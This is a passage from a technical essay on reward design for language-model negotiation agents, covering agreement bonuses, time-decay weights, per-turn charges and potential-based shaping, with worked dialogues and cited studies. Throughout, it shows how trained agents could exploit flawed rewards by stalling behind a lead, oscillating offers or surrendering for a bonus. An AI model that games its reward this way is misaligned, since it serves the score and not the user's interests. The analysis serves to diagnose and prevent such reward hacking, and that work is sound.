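A bonus of 2 treats the buyer as preferring to pay $350 rather than leave without a deal, for an item the seller first offered at $200. This calculation ignores the clip on large moves. Similarly, it treats the creditor with a 19-day target, facing a debtor who opens at 152 days, as preferring to accept payment in about 350 days rather than leave without a deal.

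A heavy penalty for failing to agree can be right when the user has nothing to fall back on. In the rescue scenario with a 90-minute target and a 60-minute opening figure, the same reward implies that the coordinator should promise help in 15 minutes rather than let the talks fail. That may be sensible if losing contact puts the survivor's life at risk, provided the team can actually arrive in 15 minutes. A creditor, by contrast, can sue or sell the debt if talks fail, yet Long and colleagues use the same ±2 for both problems.

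Penalizing failure also suits some cooperative tasks. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to resolve moral dilemmas from opposing viewpoints. A language model scored their joint solution from 0 to 5, and they received 0 if they failed to agree. The aim was a workable plan, and neither side had a private alternative to agreement.

### When no price is good enough

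Suppose the buyer can spend at most $180 and the seller cannot go below $190, so no price suits both. Under a reward of ±2, a deal at $190 returns 1.2 and walking away returns −2, because the formula omits the buyer's budget. The agent would learn to overspend unless something else stopped it.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tested for this error with 400 scenarios in which no price suited both sides. They first trained models to imitate recorded negotiations, then used GRPO with a reward based mainly on the agent's share of the available surplus and on following the rules of the exchange. The reward included no bonus for agreement, but a justified walk-away and a deal that broke the agent's own limit both earned zero for the outcome. When their 8-billion-parameter model played the seller against its training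 opponent, it made deals in 0.5% of these scenarios after imitation and 4% after GRPO. Against an unfamiliar opponent, the rate rose from 0.25% to 6.5%. A 14-billion-parameter model stayed at or below 0.25%.

Bergemann and colleagues say this tie at zero causes a general bias towards closing deals, and they propose an explicit penalty for deals that break the agent's limit. The tie gives the agent no reason to refuse a bad deal, but it does not fully explain the results when good deals were possible. After imitation, the 8-billion-parameter buyer closed about 70% of those talks against its training opponent and captured 40.8% of the surplus in each deal on average, or about 0.29 across all of them. After GRPO it captured 20.4% per deal, so its average could not have exceeded 0.20 even if it had closed every talk. The outcome part of the reward therefore fell during training. One possible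 cause is that the rest of the reward gives up to 1.5 for well-formed actions and consistent offers, and a short negotiation has fewer chances to break those rules.

The larger model seems to have done better as seller by closing more often. After imitation, it reached agreement in 49.3% of the talks where a good deal existed, and GRPO raised this to 99%. It then captured 40.2% of the surplus per deal, or an average of 0.40 across those talks, slightly above the highest average that the reported range of gains from imitation would allow. A higher agreement rate is a bad sign only if the agent gives up more than the extra agreements are worth.

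### Rewards that make some deals worse than none

*The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous conference submission, makes the most direct attempt to train for a fallback. When two sides divide several kinds of items, an agent that gets at least 40% of its maximum possible value receives that fraction as its reward. It receives −0.5 for a worse deal and 0 for no deal. Price negotiations keep an ordinary surplus reward because a fixed threshold would penalize deals with a small profit.

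On Deal or No Deal, a game of dividing books, hats and balls, an agent trained with the ordinary reward reached agreement in 90% of its negotiations, and those deals averaged 0.55 of the maximum score. The agent with the threshold reached agreement in 78%, with an average of 0.70. When failures count as zero, the averages are 0.50 and 0.55, a smaller improvement than in the completed deals alone. On CaSiNo, a game about sharing camping supplies, the threshold agent averaged 0.44 by this measure when playing the stronger opponent GPT-5.4, while the ordinary agent averaged 0.48. The threshold agent would do better there only if failing to agree were worth more than about 0.22 of the maximum.

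A threshold of 0.4 also differs from a fallback worth 0.4. With a real fallback, a deal at 0.4 would be no better than leaving, but under the threshold reward it is 0.4 better. To choose a risky deal at 0.8 over a sure one at 0.5, an agent needs a success chance of 0.625 under the threshold reward but only 0.25 with the real fallback. An agent trained with the threshold can learn which deals to refuse, but it will be too cautious about holding out for better deals when it has a good fallback.

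*The Art of Saying No* acknowledges that a real fallback is private, depends on the situation and can change during the talks, and it suggests an adaptive threshold. To test its choice of 0.4, the paper applied other thresholds to finished dialogues without retraining, so it remains unknown how an agent trained at 0.2 or 0.6 would behave.

In other designs, the task determines the reward for failing to reach agreement. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task's own payoff when an agent uses an explicit walk-away action and gives zero for timeouts. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the seller can approach several buyers within one episode, so it has to find its alternatives by asking. Offering or accepting a price below cost earns a reward of −1.

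Firms have the same difficulty with human negotiators. Vantage Partners, a consultancy, warns that sales teams paid to close deals will close some that the firm should refuse, and it advises rewarding only deals that beat the alternative. To follow this advice with a trained agent, the designer has to record the value of the user's fallback in each training scenario before choosing B. If nobody can supply that value, the designer can still convert the proposed bonus into a walk-away price and ask whether the user would pay it.

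## Weighting turns by time

Dialogues A and C both end at $150, but the buyer in C takes 24 more turns to get there. Most users would prefer A, because every extra turn costs money to run and gives the other side another chance to leave. Utility and the unweighted net reward are the same for both dialogues, so a designer who cares about time has to add something that distinguishes them. Long and colleagues shrink the step reward as the talks go on.

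### The decay weight

They multiply the step reward at turn t by

w(t) = 1 − t/30, never below 0,

where 30 is the turn limit. A concession of a tenth of the gap therefore earns 0.09 at turn 3 and 0.01 at turn 27. Long and colleagues describe this as an implicit penalty on length, which saves them from adding a separate charge for each turn. The weight does not apply to the ±2 for the outcome.

However, the weight multiplies movement, so the step reward is zero whatever the weight if both sides repeat their offers. Waiting changes the return only by reducing the weight on both sides' later moves. The agent gets less credit for the counterparty's later concessions but is also penalized less for its own later retreats. When the two sides move by the same amount, these effects cancel. If the buyer and seller in A waited until turn 27 before moving to $150, the seller's concession would add 0.05,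 the buyer's retreat would subtract 0.05, and the return would be the same as if they had moved at turn 3.

The next table applies the full formula to the four dialogues and scores acceptances as moves. The totals are calculated from the formula, not reported by Long and colleagues.

| Dialogue | Weighted step rewards | Outcome | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both move to $150 at turn 3 | 0.45 − 0.45 | +2 | 2.00 |
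| B: buyer accepts $200 at turn 1 | −0.97 | +2 | 1.03 |
| C: seller drops to $150 at turn 3, buyer accepts at turn 27 | 0.45 − 0.05 | +2 | 2.40 |
| D: nobody moves, talks fail | 0 | −2 | −2.00 |

The buyer in C earns 0.40 more reward than the buyer in A by stalling, though both get the same price. The seller concedes at turn 3 in both dialogues, when the weight is 0.9. The buyer in A retreats at that weight too, while the buyer in C waits until the weight has fallen to 0.1. Long and colleagues kept the bonus constant to avoid penalizing a late close twice, but here their reward does not penalize it at all. In a GRPO group containing all four dialogues, C gets an advantage of 0.89 and A gets 0.66. In a group containing only A and C, C would get +1 and A would get −1, so training would reinforce the stalling and discourage the quick compromise.

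A buyer who gives in also loses less reward by doing so later. Paying the full $200 earns 1.03 at turn 1 and 1.90 at turn 27. At turn 30 the weight is zero, so if the rules allow a deal on the last turn, a buyer who repeats $100 throughout and then pays $200 earns 2.00, exactly what the buyer in A earns for getting the price down to $150.

### Where the extra reward comes from

A rearrangement called summation by parts explains these results. Define the agent's lead as everything the counterparty has conceded so far minus everything the agent has retreated, both as shares of the gap. The unweighted step reward is then the change in the lead. Write L₁ for the lead after turn 1, L₂ for the lead after turn 2, and so on up to the final turn T. The lead starts at zero, so the weighted total is

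w(1)L₁ + w(2)(L₂ − L₁) + … + w(T)(L_T − L_{T−1}).

Every lead before the last appears twice, with a plus sign at its own turn's weight and with a minus sign at the next turn's weight. Those weights differ by 1/30, so collecting the terms gives

weighted total = w(T) × L_T + (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_{T−1}) / 30.

If the weight is constant, the second part disappears and only the final position counts, which is the telescoping described earlier. If the weight falls, the agent also receives 1/30 of its lead at every turn before the last. In C the lead is 0.5 for the 24 turns from turn 3 to turn 26, which adds 24 × 0.5 / 30 = 0.40. The final lead is zero because $150 splits the gap evenly, so these additions account for the whole difference from A.

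The weight does penalize delay when the lead is negative. Suppose the buyer offers $150 at turn 3 and the seller repeats $200 until turn 27, then accepts. The return is 1.60, which is 0.80 less than in C for the same price agreed at the same turn. The weight therefore rewards the agent for getting the other side to move first, rather than penalizing length. That may be sensible for a model that tends to give in early.

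When an agent holds at its target while the counterparty offers a deal worth p, each turn the agent delays accepting adds (1 − p)/30 to its return. Worse offers make this gain larger. A buyer gains 0.017 per turn when the seller offers $150, and 0.03 when the seller offers $190.

The agent can also create a lead without the counterparty's help. Suppose the buyer lowers its offer from $100 to $50 at turn 2, hardening by half a gap, and returns to $100 at turn 28. The first move adds 0.47 to its reward and the second subtracts 0.03, so the buyer gains 0.43 even though its offer is back at $100. The clipping exploit needed one move larger than twice the gap, but this one works with moderate moves that clipping doesn't affect.

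Limiting offers to the range between the seller's opening price and the buyer's target prevents the clipping exploit and also removes this gain. It does not help with C, where every offer is already within that range. A designer who wants to keep a time weight can instead put the decay inside a potential, so that it applies to the position rather than to each move.

Auditors of such a reward should also check what t counts. If t counts only the agent's own messages but the limit of 30 covers both sides' messages, the weight falls only to about 0.5 by the end, so a stalling message there still earns about half as much as one at the start.

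### How far the incentive reaches training

Stalling risks losing the deal, and the large bonus for agreement increases that loss. If the seller in C walks away before the buyer accepts, the return is −1.55 instead of 2.40. Settling at turn 3 guarantees 2.00, so stalling has the higher expected return only if at least 90% of stalled talks still end in a deal. With a bonus and penalty of 0.5, which came closer to the order of utility, that threshold falls to 58%. A designer who shrinks the bonus to discourage agreement on poor terms therefore makes stalling more attractive, unless they also remove the decay weight.

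Some language-model counterparties keep negotiating long enough for stalling to work. The debtor that repeated 152 days for all 30 turns never walked out, although those talks failed at the turn limit. An agent that has learned to stall must still accept before the turn limit.

The bonus causes a different problem late in the talks. At turn 27, the weight reduces the difference between a deal at the target and a deal at the seller's opening price from 2 to 0.2, while the full ±2 still applies to failure. If all the movement happens at that turn, a buyer choosing between a certain deal at $150 and a possible one at $120 should hold out only if its chance of success is above 98.5%, compared with 87% without the weight. The formula therefore encourages the agent to wait early on and to accept almost any price near the end.

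EmoDistill's emotion selector has a safeguard against stalling that does not appear in the formula for the return. The return arrives at the last turn, and training discounts all of it, including the bonus, by a factor of 0.95 or 0.99 per turn, so the same deal earns less reward if it closes later.

| Dialogue | Return | Discounted at 0.99 | Discounted at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
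| B | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| C | 2.40 | 1.83 | 0.60 |
| D | −2.00 | −1.48 | −0.43 |

Any factor below about 0.992 puts A ahead of C, so 0.99 is only just low enough. A factor of 0.95 easily stops the stalling but rewards surrender. Paying $200 at turn 1 is then worth more than agreeing on $150 at turn 14 or later, because the agent gets the large bonus sooner. The full system's debt talks lasted 15 rounds on average, so an agreement that late is realistic. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a late breakdown, so an agent that expects to fail does better by delaying the failure.

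The return also counts in choosing which messages to imitate. It is undiscounted and has half weight there, so it adds 0.20 more to the score of a message from C than to one from A. The judge is instructed to mark down repeated offers that neither advance nor close the talks, so most of the idle messages in C would probably lose more from the judge than they gained from the return.

The published results show no sign that the decay weight shortened the talks. On the debt problem, talks averaged 10.0 rounds when guided by a selector trained on the weighted return, and 7.4 rounds when the selector was trained on the judge's score for each message, which contains no decay weight. Utility was similar, at 63.6% and 61.0% respectively. With 20 test scenarios and a wide spread in length, the difference in rounds could be due to chance.

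Shorter talks are not necessarily better, either. On the hospital problem, the selector cut the average from 4.5 rounds to 3.1 but also reduced utility to zero. Long and colleagues warn that a policy can reduce the number of rounds by accepting too early.

### Charging for turns directly

The reward could instead subtract a fixed amount for every turn, whether or not anyone moves. Suppose it is final utility minus 0.02 per turn. A then earns 0.44 and C earns −0.04, so the agent has a clear reason to prefer the quick compromise. But the buyer in C would have earned slightly more, −0.02, by paying the full $200 at turn 1. A negotiation that fails at turn 30 earns −0.60, so the deduction also penalizes breakdown, which pushes the agent towards accepting poor offers.

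If the agent can walk away, the per-turn charge may teach it to leave talks that would have succeeded. A deal at $180 is worth 0.20 in utility, but if it takes 12 turns the agent ends with −0.04, whereas leaving at turn 1 would have left it with −0.02. Economists have found the same effect in theory. *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs* (Cramton, 1991) models a buyer and a seller who alternate offers, discount later payoffs and also pay a cost to bargain. The result can be immediate trade, delayed trade or immediate termination, depending on how much there is to gain and how the costs compare. With discounting alone, termination never occurs.

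A milder version penalizes only unusually long talks. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* gives the seller up to 12 rounds, with no penalty for the first nine. The penalty then rises linearly to 0.05 at round 12. Failing to agree earns −0.3, so talks that run out of time earn −0.35. These amounts were set before training and never tuned, and the length penalty was kept much smaller than the reward for the outcome.

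When scaled to a 30-turn limit, this penalty starts after turn 22.5 and reaches 0.03 at turn 27. A receives a reward of 0.50 and C receives 0.47, which is enough of a difference for GRPO to favour A in a group containing only those two. The weakness is that stalling before the soft limit isn't penalised, so a buyer who accepted $150 at turn 22 would receive the same reward as the buyer in A. The system's prompts also add some pressure by telling both sides to converge from turn 16 of 24.

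### Dividing by the length of the dialogue

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, made length a divisor. EvoEmo searches for good rules for switching a buyer between seven emotions. It tries a population of rules in simulated negotiations, keeps the ones that score best, and mixes and alters them to make the next generation. A rule's score, up to a constant multiplier, is

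savings / (1 + log(number of rounds)),

or zero if there is no deal. Savings here means the share of the distance between the seller's asking price and its cost.

With utility in place of savings, one round per turn and natural logarithms, A scores 0.24, C scores 0.12, and B and D stay at zero. Division therefore discourages stalling without scoring a worthless deal above no deal. It penalizes delay most in the first few rounds, though, when a firm reply is most likely to bring the price down. Going from one round to two cuts the score by 41%, so an agent offered half the gap in the first round would need about 85% of it in the second to make waiting worthwhile. Going from 20 rounds to 21 cuts the score by only 1.2%, which gives a buyer who has already dragged the talks out that long little reason to stop.

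EvoEmo also compared two simpler scores: savings divided by rounds, and savings minus rounds. Buyers reached agreement every time under both. Division gave savings of 39.4% in 5.8 rounds, and subtraction gave 40.5% in 7.5 rounds. Taken literally, the subtraction score would make accepting the seller's first offer the best policy, because savings cannot exceed 1 and a single extra round would outweigh any possible improvement in price. The buyers kept negotiating, so either the code rescaled the terms or a search over emotions could not produce a buyer that accepted immediately. The comparison is weak evidence about how an agent that chooses its own offers would respond to either score.

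### Discounting the final utility

The remaining option is to discount the final utility. A complete surrender is worth zero at any turn, so discounting never makes it better than holding out. This is an advantage over discounting a bonus for agreement, which an agent can collect early by paying the full price.

The next table compares the rules. The last column gives the latest turn at which a buyer would still prefer a $120 deal to a $150 deal at turn 3. If that turn is early, the rule pushes the agent to concede.

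| Rule applied to final utility | A | B | C | D | $120 worth waiting for until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 charge per turn | 0.44 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.60 | turn 17 |
| Soft limit, with −0.3 for no deal | 0.50 | 0 | 0.47 | −0.35 | turn 30 |
| Division by 1 + log(turns) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | turn 10 |
| Discount factor 0.95 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | turn 12 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | turn 30 |

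Unlike the decay weight, all of them rank A above C. The soft limit and the 0.99 discount do so without making the buyer give up on a better price. The stronger rules suit a user who loses something with each turn, for instance when a rescue cannot begin until the call ends. When a turn costs only a fraction of a cent in computing, the stronger rules train the agent to give up more money on the price than it saves by finishing early.

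### Impatience as a bargaining weakness

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) provides the standard theory of how impatience affects a bargain. Two players divide a fixed surplus of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any split by a discount factor δ. Rubinstein looked for a perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best reply to the other's at every point in the talks.

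With equal discount factors, the answer takes two lines. Let x be the share a proposer can secure. A player who rejects an offer becomes the proposer next round and gets x then, which is worth δx now, so the current proposer must offer δx and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − δx, and therefore x = 1/(1 + δ).

The responder gets δ/(1 + δ) and accepts at once, because waiting would not get it more. With δ at 0.95, the proposer gets 0.513 and the responder gets 0.487. This small advantage of going first depends on the rules. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round, with a small penalty that rises with the share. As the penalty approaches zero and the number of rounds grows, the shares swap and the responder gets the larger one.

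Unequal patience affects the split far more than going first does. If the proposer's discount factor is d₁ and the responder's is d₂, the proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂) of the surplus. A proposer with a factor of 0.95 facing a responder with 0.99 gets only 0.17, and its share approaches zero as the responder's factor approaches 1. If each round has a fixed cost instead of a discount, a proposer whose cost is even slightly higher than the responder's gets only a share equal to the responder's cost.

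In training, the designer discounts the negotiating agent's reward or penalizes it for each turn, while the counterparty is a fixed language model that receives no reward and loses nothing by waiting. In Rubinstein's model, an agent in a similar position would give up nearly everything.

A real counterparty will not exploit the weakness so thoroughly, because it doesn't know the agent's discount factor. People also don't play the equilibrium exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness affected the results, as well as rationality. The explanation that fit the results best included a bias towards refusing unequal offers. The equilibrium prediction becomes more relevant if the counterparty also learns during training, because it could discover that waiting makes the agent give in.

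Discounting changes the agent's own calculation even against an opponent that never adapts. The agent should accept an offer worth p whenever p exceeds γ times what it expects next turn. With γ at 0.95, a buyer offered $150 should not wait five turns to save less than about $15. With γ at 0.99, that threshold falls to about $2.60, which leaves the agent much more room to bargain but still gives it a reason to close once the seller has stopped moving.

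## Using a potential-based reward instead

Stalling behind a lead and moving offers back and forth pay for the same reason: two routes to the same deal can earn different step rewards. A designer can rule this out by giving every state of the talks a score, called its potential and written Φ, and paying the agent only the discounted change in that score:

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

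In the standard cautionary example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for getting closer to a goal. They did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on every lap. The buyer who alternates between $100 and $150 under a one-sided narrowing reward exploits the same fault. A potential-based reward would subtract on the half of the circle that leads away from the goal what it added on the other half.

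### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues asked which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. *Robusta* (2021) restates both parts of their theorem. The first part is sufficiency, meaning that if the added reward is potential-based, every policy that is optimal with it is also optimal without it.

The proof is the telescoping sum with a discount factor. Number the states from the opening, s₀, to the end of the talks, s_T, and leave the first reward undiscounted. The added rewards come to

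[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

When the shaping rewards are added up over an episode, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change it because it depends only on the opening state.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that potential-based shaping lowers each episode's return by the potential of its first state, and each policy's average return by the average of that potential. The shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including bad ones, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. It also preserves preferences between gambles in bargaining. A buyer choosing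 between a sure price of $150 and a possible $120 still needs a 0.625 chance of success before holding out, the same as with utility alone.

By the second half of the theorem, necessity, any added reward that is not potential-based will fail for some combination of environment and original reward, where every policy that is optimal with the addition is suboptimal without it. The addition may still be harmless in a particular environment. Suppose the true reward is utility, and the designer adds 2 for agreement and −2 for breakdown. Against a seller who always accepts $100, this is harmless, because asking for $100 earns both the highest utility and the bonus. Against a seller who accepts $100 half the time and otherwise leaves, asking for $100 returns 0.5 on average and paying $200 returns 2, so the agent is better rewarded for paying $200 even though asking for $100 has higher expected utility.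 A designer who knows enough about the counterparty could justify a reward that is not potential-based, but few designers know that much.

### Why finished talks must score zero

Assigning potentials to the outcomes doesn't get round this. If a deal has a potential of 2, a breakdown −2 and every other state 0, the bonus becomes a difference of potentials, but the sum in the proof keeps the term γ^T Φ(s_T), which now depends on how the talks ended.

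Grzes (2017) set out the condition that closes this gap, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain it intuitively in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent reaches that state and subtracts it at the next step. The final state has no next step, so its potential must be zero, or the agent keeps it. Giving every final state the same non-zero potential isn't safe either when γ is below 1, because the amount the agent keeps is scaled by γ^T, which shrinks as the talks get longer.

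The condition also applies when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. A negotiation can end in agreement, in a walk-away or at the turn limit, and code that applies the condition to the first two may not apply it to the third. In dialogue E, where the seller drops to $150 and the talks then reach the turn limit, the buyer would then keep a reward of 0.5 for a failed negotiation.

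### Rescoring the dialogues

The agent's lead, meaning the counterparty's concessions minus the agent's own retreat, is a natural potential for bargaining. It is zero at the opening, so even the constant disappears. It depends on the opening offer as well as the current ones, which is fine because *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a potential may take the whole history of states as its input.

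Let Φ be the lead during the talks and zero once they end, and let utility be the true reward, given at the end. Without discounting, the dialogues score as follows.

| Dialogue | Shaping before the last turn | Shaping at the last turn | Utility | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both move to $150 at turn 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: buyer accepts $200 at turn 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: seller drops at turn 3, buyer accepts at turn 27 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
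| D: nobody moves, talks fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: seller drops at turn 3, talks fail | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The return equals the utility in every row, so stalling and surrender gain nothing. EmoDistill's formula, by contrast, gave C 2.40 against 2.00 for A and put B far above D. Rows with equal utility still tie, because shaping doesn't change which outcomes the true reward favors. A designer who wants A to beat C has to build that preference into the true reward, for instance by discounting it.

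The step reward must then use the same discount factor. Suppose training discounts by 0.95 per turn, but the code rewards plain changes in the lead, with no γ in the formula. In C, the buyer gains 0.5 at turn 3, discounted to 0.43, and loses 0.5 at turn 27, discounted to 0.13. The difference exactly offsets the lower value of a late deal, so A and C both return 0.43 and the discount no longer discourages stalling. With γ in the formula, the shaping sums to zero and C returns 0.13.

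Using the lead also keeps the counterweight to early concessions that Long and colleagues wanted from their reward. If the buyer offers $150 while the seller is asking $200, the lead falls to −0.5 and the buyer immediately loses 0.5. If the seller accepts, the buyer receives 0.5 in utility on the last turn and regains the 0.5 it lost. Because the penalty is returned, it discourages early concessions without becoming part of the agent's objective.

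The potential could also be the value of the counterparty's standing offer, which the agent could get by accepting immediately. Then making an offer brings no penalty, accepting the standing offer earns zero at the last turn, and letting the talks fail loses the offer's full value. This potential is closer to the one theory recommends, which is the best return still obtainable from each state. I expect it to suit an agent that tends to hold out too long, and the lead to suit one that gives in too easily, but no experiment compares them.

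### Where EmoDistill's step term departs

Long and colleagues build their step term from changes in the lead, so it resembles a potential-based reward. One difference is that it keeps the final lead, even after a breakdown.

Setting the final potential to zero alone would make their reward worse. Their outcome reward is +2 for any deal, so only the step term depends on price. Without it, A, B and C would each return 2, and the agent would have no reason to prefer $150 to $200. The outcome reward therefore has to depend on price as well. Shaping preserves the outcome reward's ranking, including any mistakes in it, so no choice of potential can teach an agent to haggle if the outcome reward only counts agreements.

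The decay weight causes the second departure, because it multiplies the change in the lead from outside, which is what makes stalling pay. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the guarantee to potentials that depend on time, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts, so a designer can put the weight inside. Without discounting, the step reward becomes

F = w(t) × lead now − w(t − 1) × lead before.

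In dialogue C, the agent then earns 0.45 for the seller's drop at turn 3, loses 0.017 on each idle turn from 4 to 26, and loses the remaining 0.067 at the close on turn 27, for a total of zero. Early concessions still earn a larger immediate reward than late ones, which was the purpose of the weight, but the agent no longer earns anything by stalling after a concession.

Moving the weight inside while keeping the final lead and the ±2 would fix only part of the reward. A and C would both return 2.00, so stalling would no longer increase the return. Paying the full $200 would lower the buyer's return by 0.97 at turn 1 but by only 0.10 at turn 27, because the final lead would still shrink with time.

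Clipping the changes in the lead is the third way the reward departs from a potential-based one. Limiting the offers instead keeps the reward potential-based, because a potential can be bounded.

### Paying the reward turn by turn

If the code adds up each dialogue's rewards and compares only the totals, an agent trained with GRPO and a correct potential learns what it would have learned from utility alone. Shaping adds the same constant to every dialogue in the group, and subtracting the average removes it. A group in which every dialogue fails therefore still provides no learning signal. EmoDistill's emotion selector would not benefit either, because Long and colleagues put the whole return on the last turn.

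The step rewards must therefore reach individual turns. A common way is to credit each turn with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end. With a potential-based reward and no discounting, the return-to-go is the final utility minus the potential at the start of the turn. In C, the first three turns each get 0.5. The later turns get 0 because the seller had already offered $150. In E, the first three turns get 0 and the later ones get −0.5 for losing the deal.

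Crediting each turn with only its own step reward would be a mistake. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, tested this kind of reward on a task where they could compute the best policy exactly. A model had to identify a hidden target by calling tools, each with a cost and a noisy answer, and then commit to a guess. Models trained on the final outcome came closest to the best policy, while models rewarded for the immediate progress of each call came closest to a short-sighted rule that looks one call ahead. A potential-based version of the step reward kept the models close to the best policy.

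Wu and colleagues then held one set of step scores fixed and varied how much later progress counted towards each action. With no credit for later progress, the reward favoured the short-sighted rule. With full credit, its expected total matched the outcome reward up to a constant. On their test cases, it stopped favouring wrong actions once the credit factor reached a value between 0.90 and 0.95. A negotiator with no credit for later turns would do badly under the lead potential, because every concession would reduce its reward and accepting a standing offer from its target would earn nothing. The experiments used small, structured tasks with a hand-written progress score, and the follow-up with a pretrained language model didn't include the potential-based reward.

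Normalisation can also break the guarantee. The step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises each reward before adding up the later ones, which subtracts the group's average reward per turn from every turn's reward. Dialogues A to D have 61 turns and a total return of 1, so that average is 0.016. The subtraction acts as a penalty of 0.016 per turn that the designer didn't choose. If the average were negative, as it could be with a penalty for breakdown, longer talks would receive more reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* includes reward normalisation among the features of modern training systems under which the classical guarantee has to hold.

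### What training finds

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which a training run of limited length may not reach. Some algorithms learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return that follows each action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several of these algorithms, an agent that starts with the potential added to its Q-values makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards.

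An agent's initial Q-values can determine whether training succeeds. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the best obtainable return from each square as the potential. This should be the most helpful potential, yet agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at zero converged quickly but took much longer to become stable, and starting at 0.01 fixed that.

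Discounting can also make the step reward negative for a small improvement. When the potential Φ is positive, this happens for any gain smaller than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ. For a buyer with a lead of 0.5 and γ at 0.95, a seller's concession of less than $2.63 earns a negative reward at that turn. With γ at 0.99, the threshold is about $0.51. Later rewards correct the total, but a new agent may first learn to avoid the messages that drew small concessions.

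Making the potential larger doesn't help, because it also increases the amount subtracted at the end. If the designer doubles the lead, accepting $120 from a seller who has come down from $200 earns 0.8 in utility but loses 1.6 in shaping reward. The closing turn therefore looks bad to an agent that has not yet learned that failure loses the same 1.6 and earns no utility. Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end. They warn that this works less well when episodes are short or when the difference between endings matters, both of which are true of negotiation.

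A potential also has to score states rather than the agent's actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) shows that if it scores actions, the agent must add the score back when choosing an action, or the guarantee fails. A language-model judge's rating of each message is a score of an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any such reward into a potential, but Behboudian and colleagues (2022) showed that the conversion can change the best policy. They suggested reducing the added reward to zero during training, so that the agent finishes on the true reward alone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes both proposals. Unlike the decay weight, this reduction depends on training progress.

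When the counterparty also learns, shaping still preserves every equilibrium (a pair of policies that are best replies to each other) and adds no new ones, but it can affect which one the agents reach. For any fixed seller policy, shaping moves all the buyer's returns by the same constant, so the buyer's best replies stay the same, as do the seller's. Bargaining usually has many equilibria. A buyer who insists on $120 and a seller who will go no lower than $120 can be in equilibrium, and so can a pair at $180. Shaping that penalises the buyer's early concessions may make it firm while the seller is still learning, and the two could then end up at $120 instead of $180.

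### Keeping part of the final potential on purpose

Some researchers have deliberately broken the zero condition because of the difficulty with groups of failures. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, trained models on long computing tasks such as repairing a damaged sales database. They generated each task from a complete correct solution, so a program could measure progress from 0 to 1 after every turn. The reward for a run was 1 for passing the final check, plus 0.25 times the progress in its final state.

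They don't zero the final potential because that would make all the failures in a group equal again, so a group with no successes would provide no training signal. If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of G attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, this happens in 66% of groups at a 5% success rate and 92% at 1%. In 192 recorded attempts at one type of task, no run earned the final reward, so none of the 24 groups had any signal until progress was included, which gave all of them one.

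Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the objective, and they bound the effect. A passing run earns 1.25 and a failing run at most 0.25, so a passing run always scores higher. A policy that passes less often can still have the higher average reward, but only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points and its failing runs end almost complete while the other policy's end almost empty.

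The gains were modest in the comparison that isolates the reward. On 18 difficult computing tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged a score of 0.29 with the progress reward and 0.25 with the final check alone, the same as before training. Given five attempts at each task, it fully solved two tasks (11%) with the progress reward and one (6%) with the final check alone. Training with the progress reward also took less compute, at 9.0 GPU-hours per step instead of 16.7, because the system had to discard and replace fewer groups. The researchers never tuned the weight of 0.25.

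Another of their variants, which is relevant to stalling, rewarded the current level of progress at every turn instead of the change in progress, and credited each turn with only its own reward. The average score was again 0.29, but the runs grew longer and more of them ran out of context before submitting anything. EmoDistill's decay weight similarly rewards a buyer for every turn it holds a lead. The tasks are very different, but the result suggests that agents respond to rewards of this kind.

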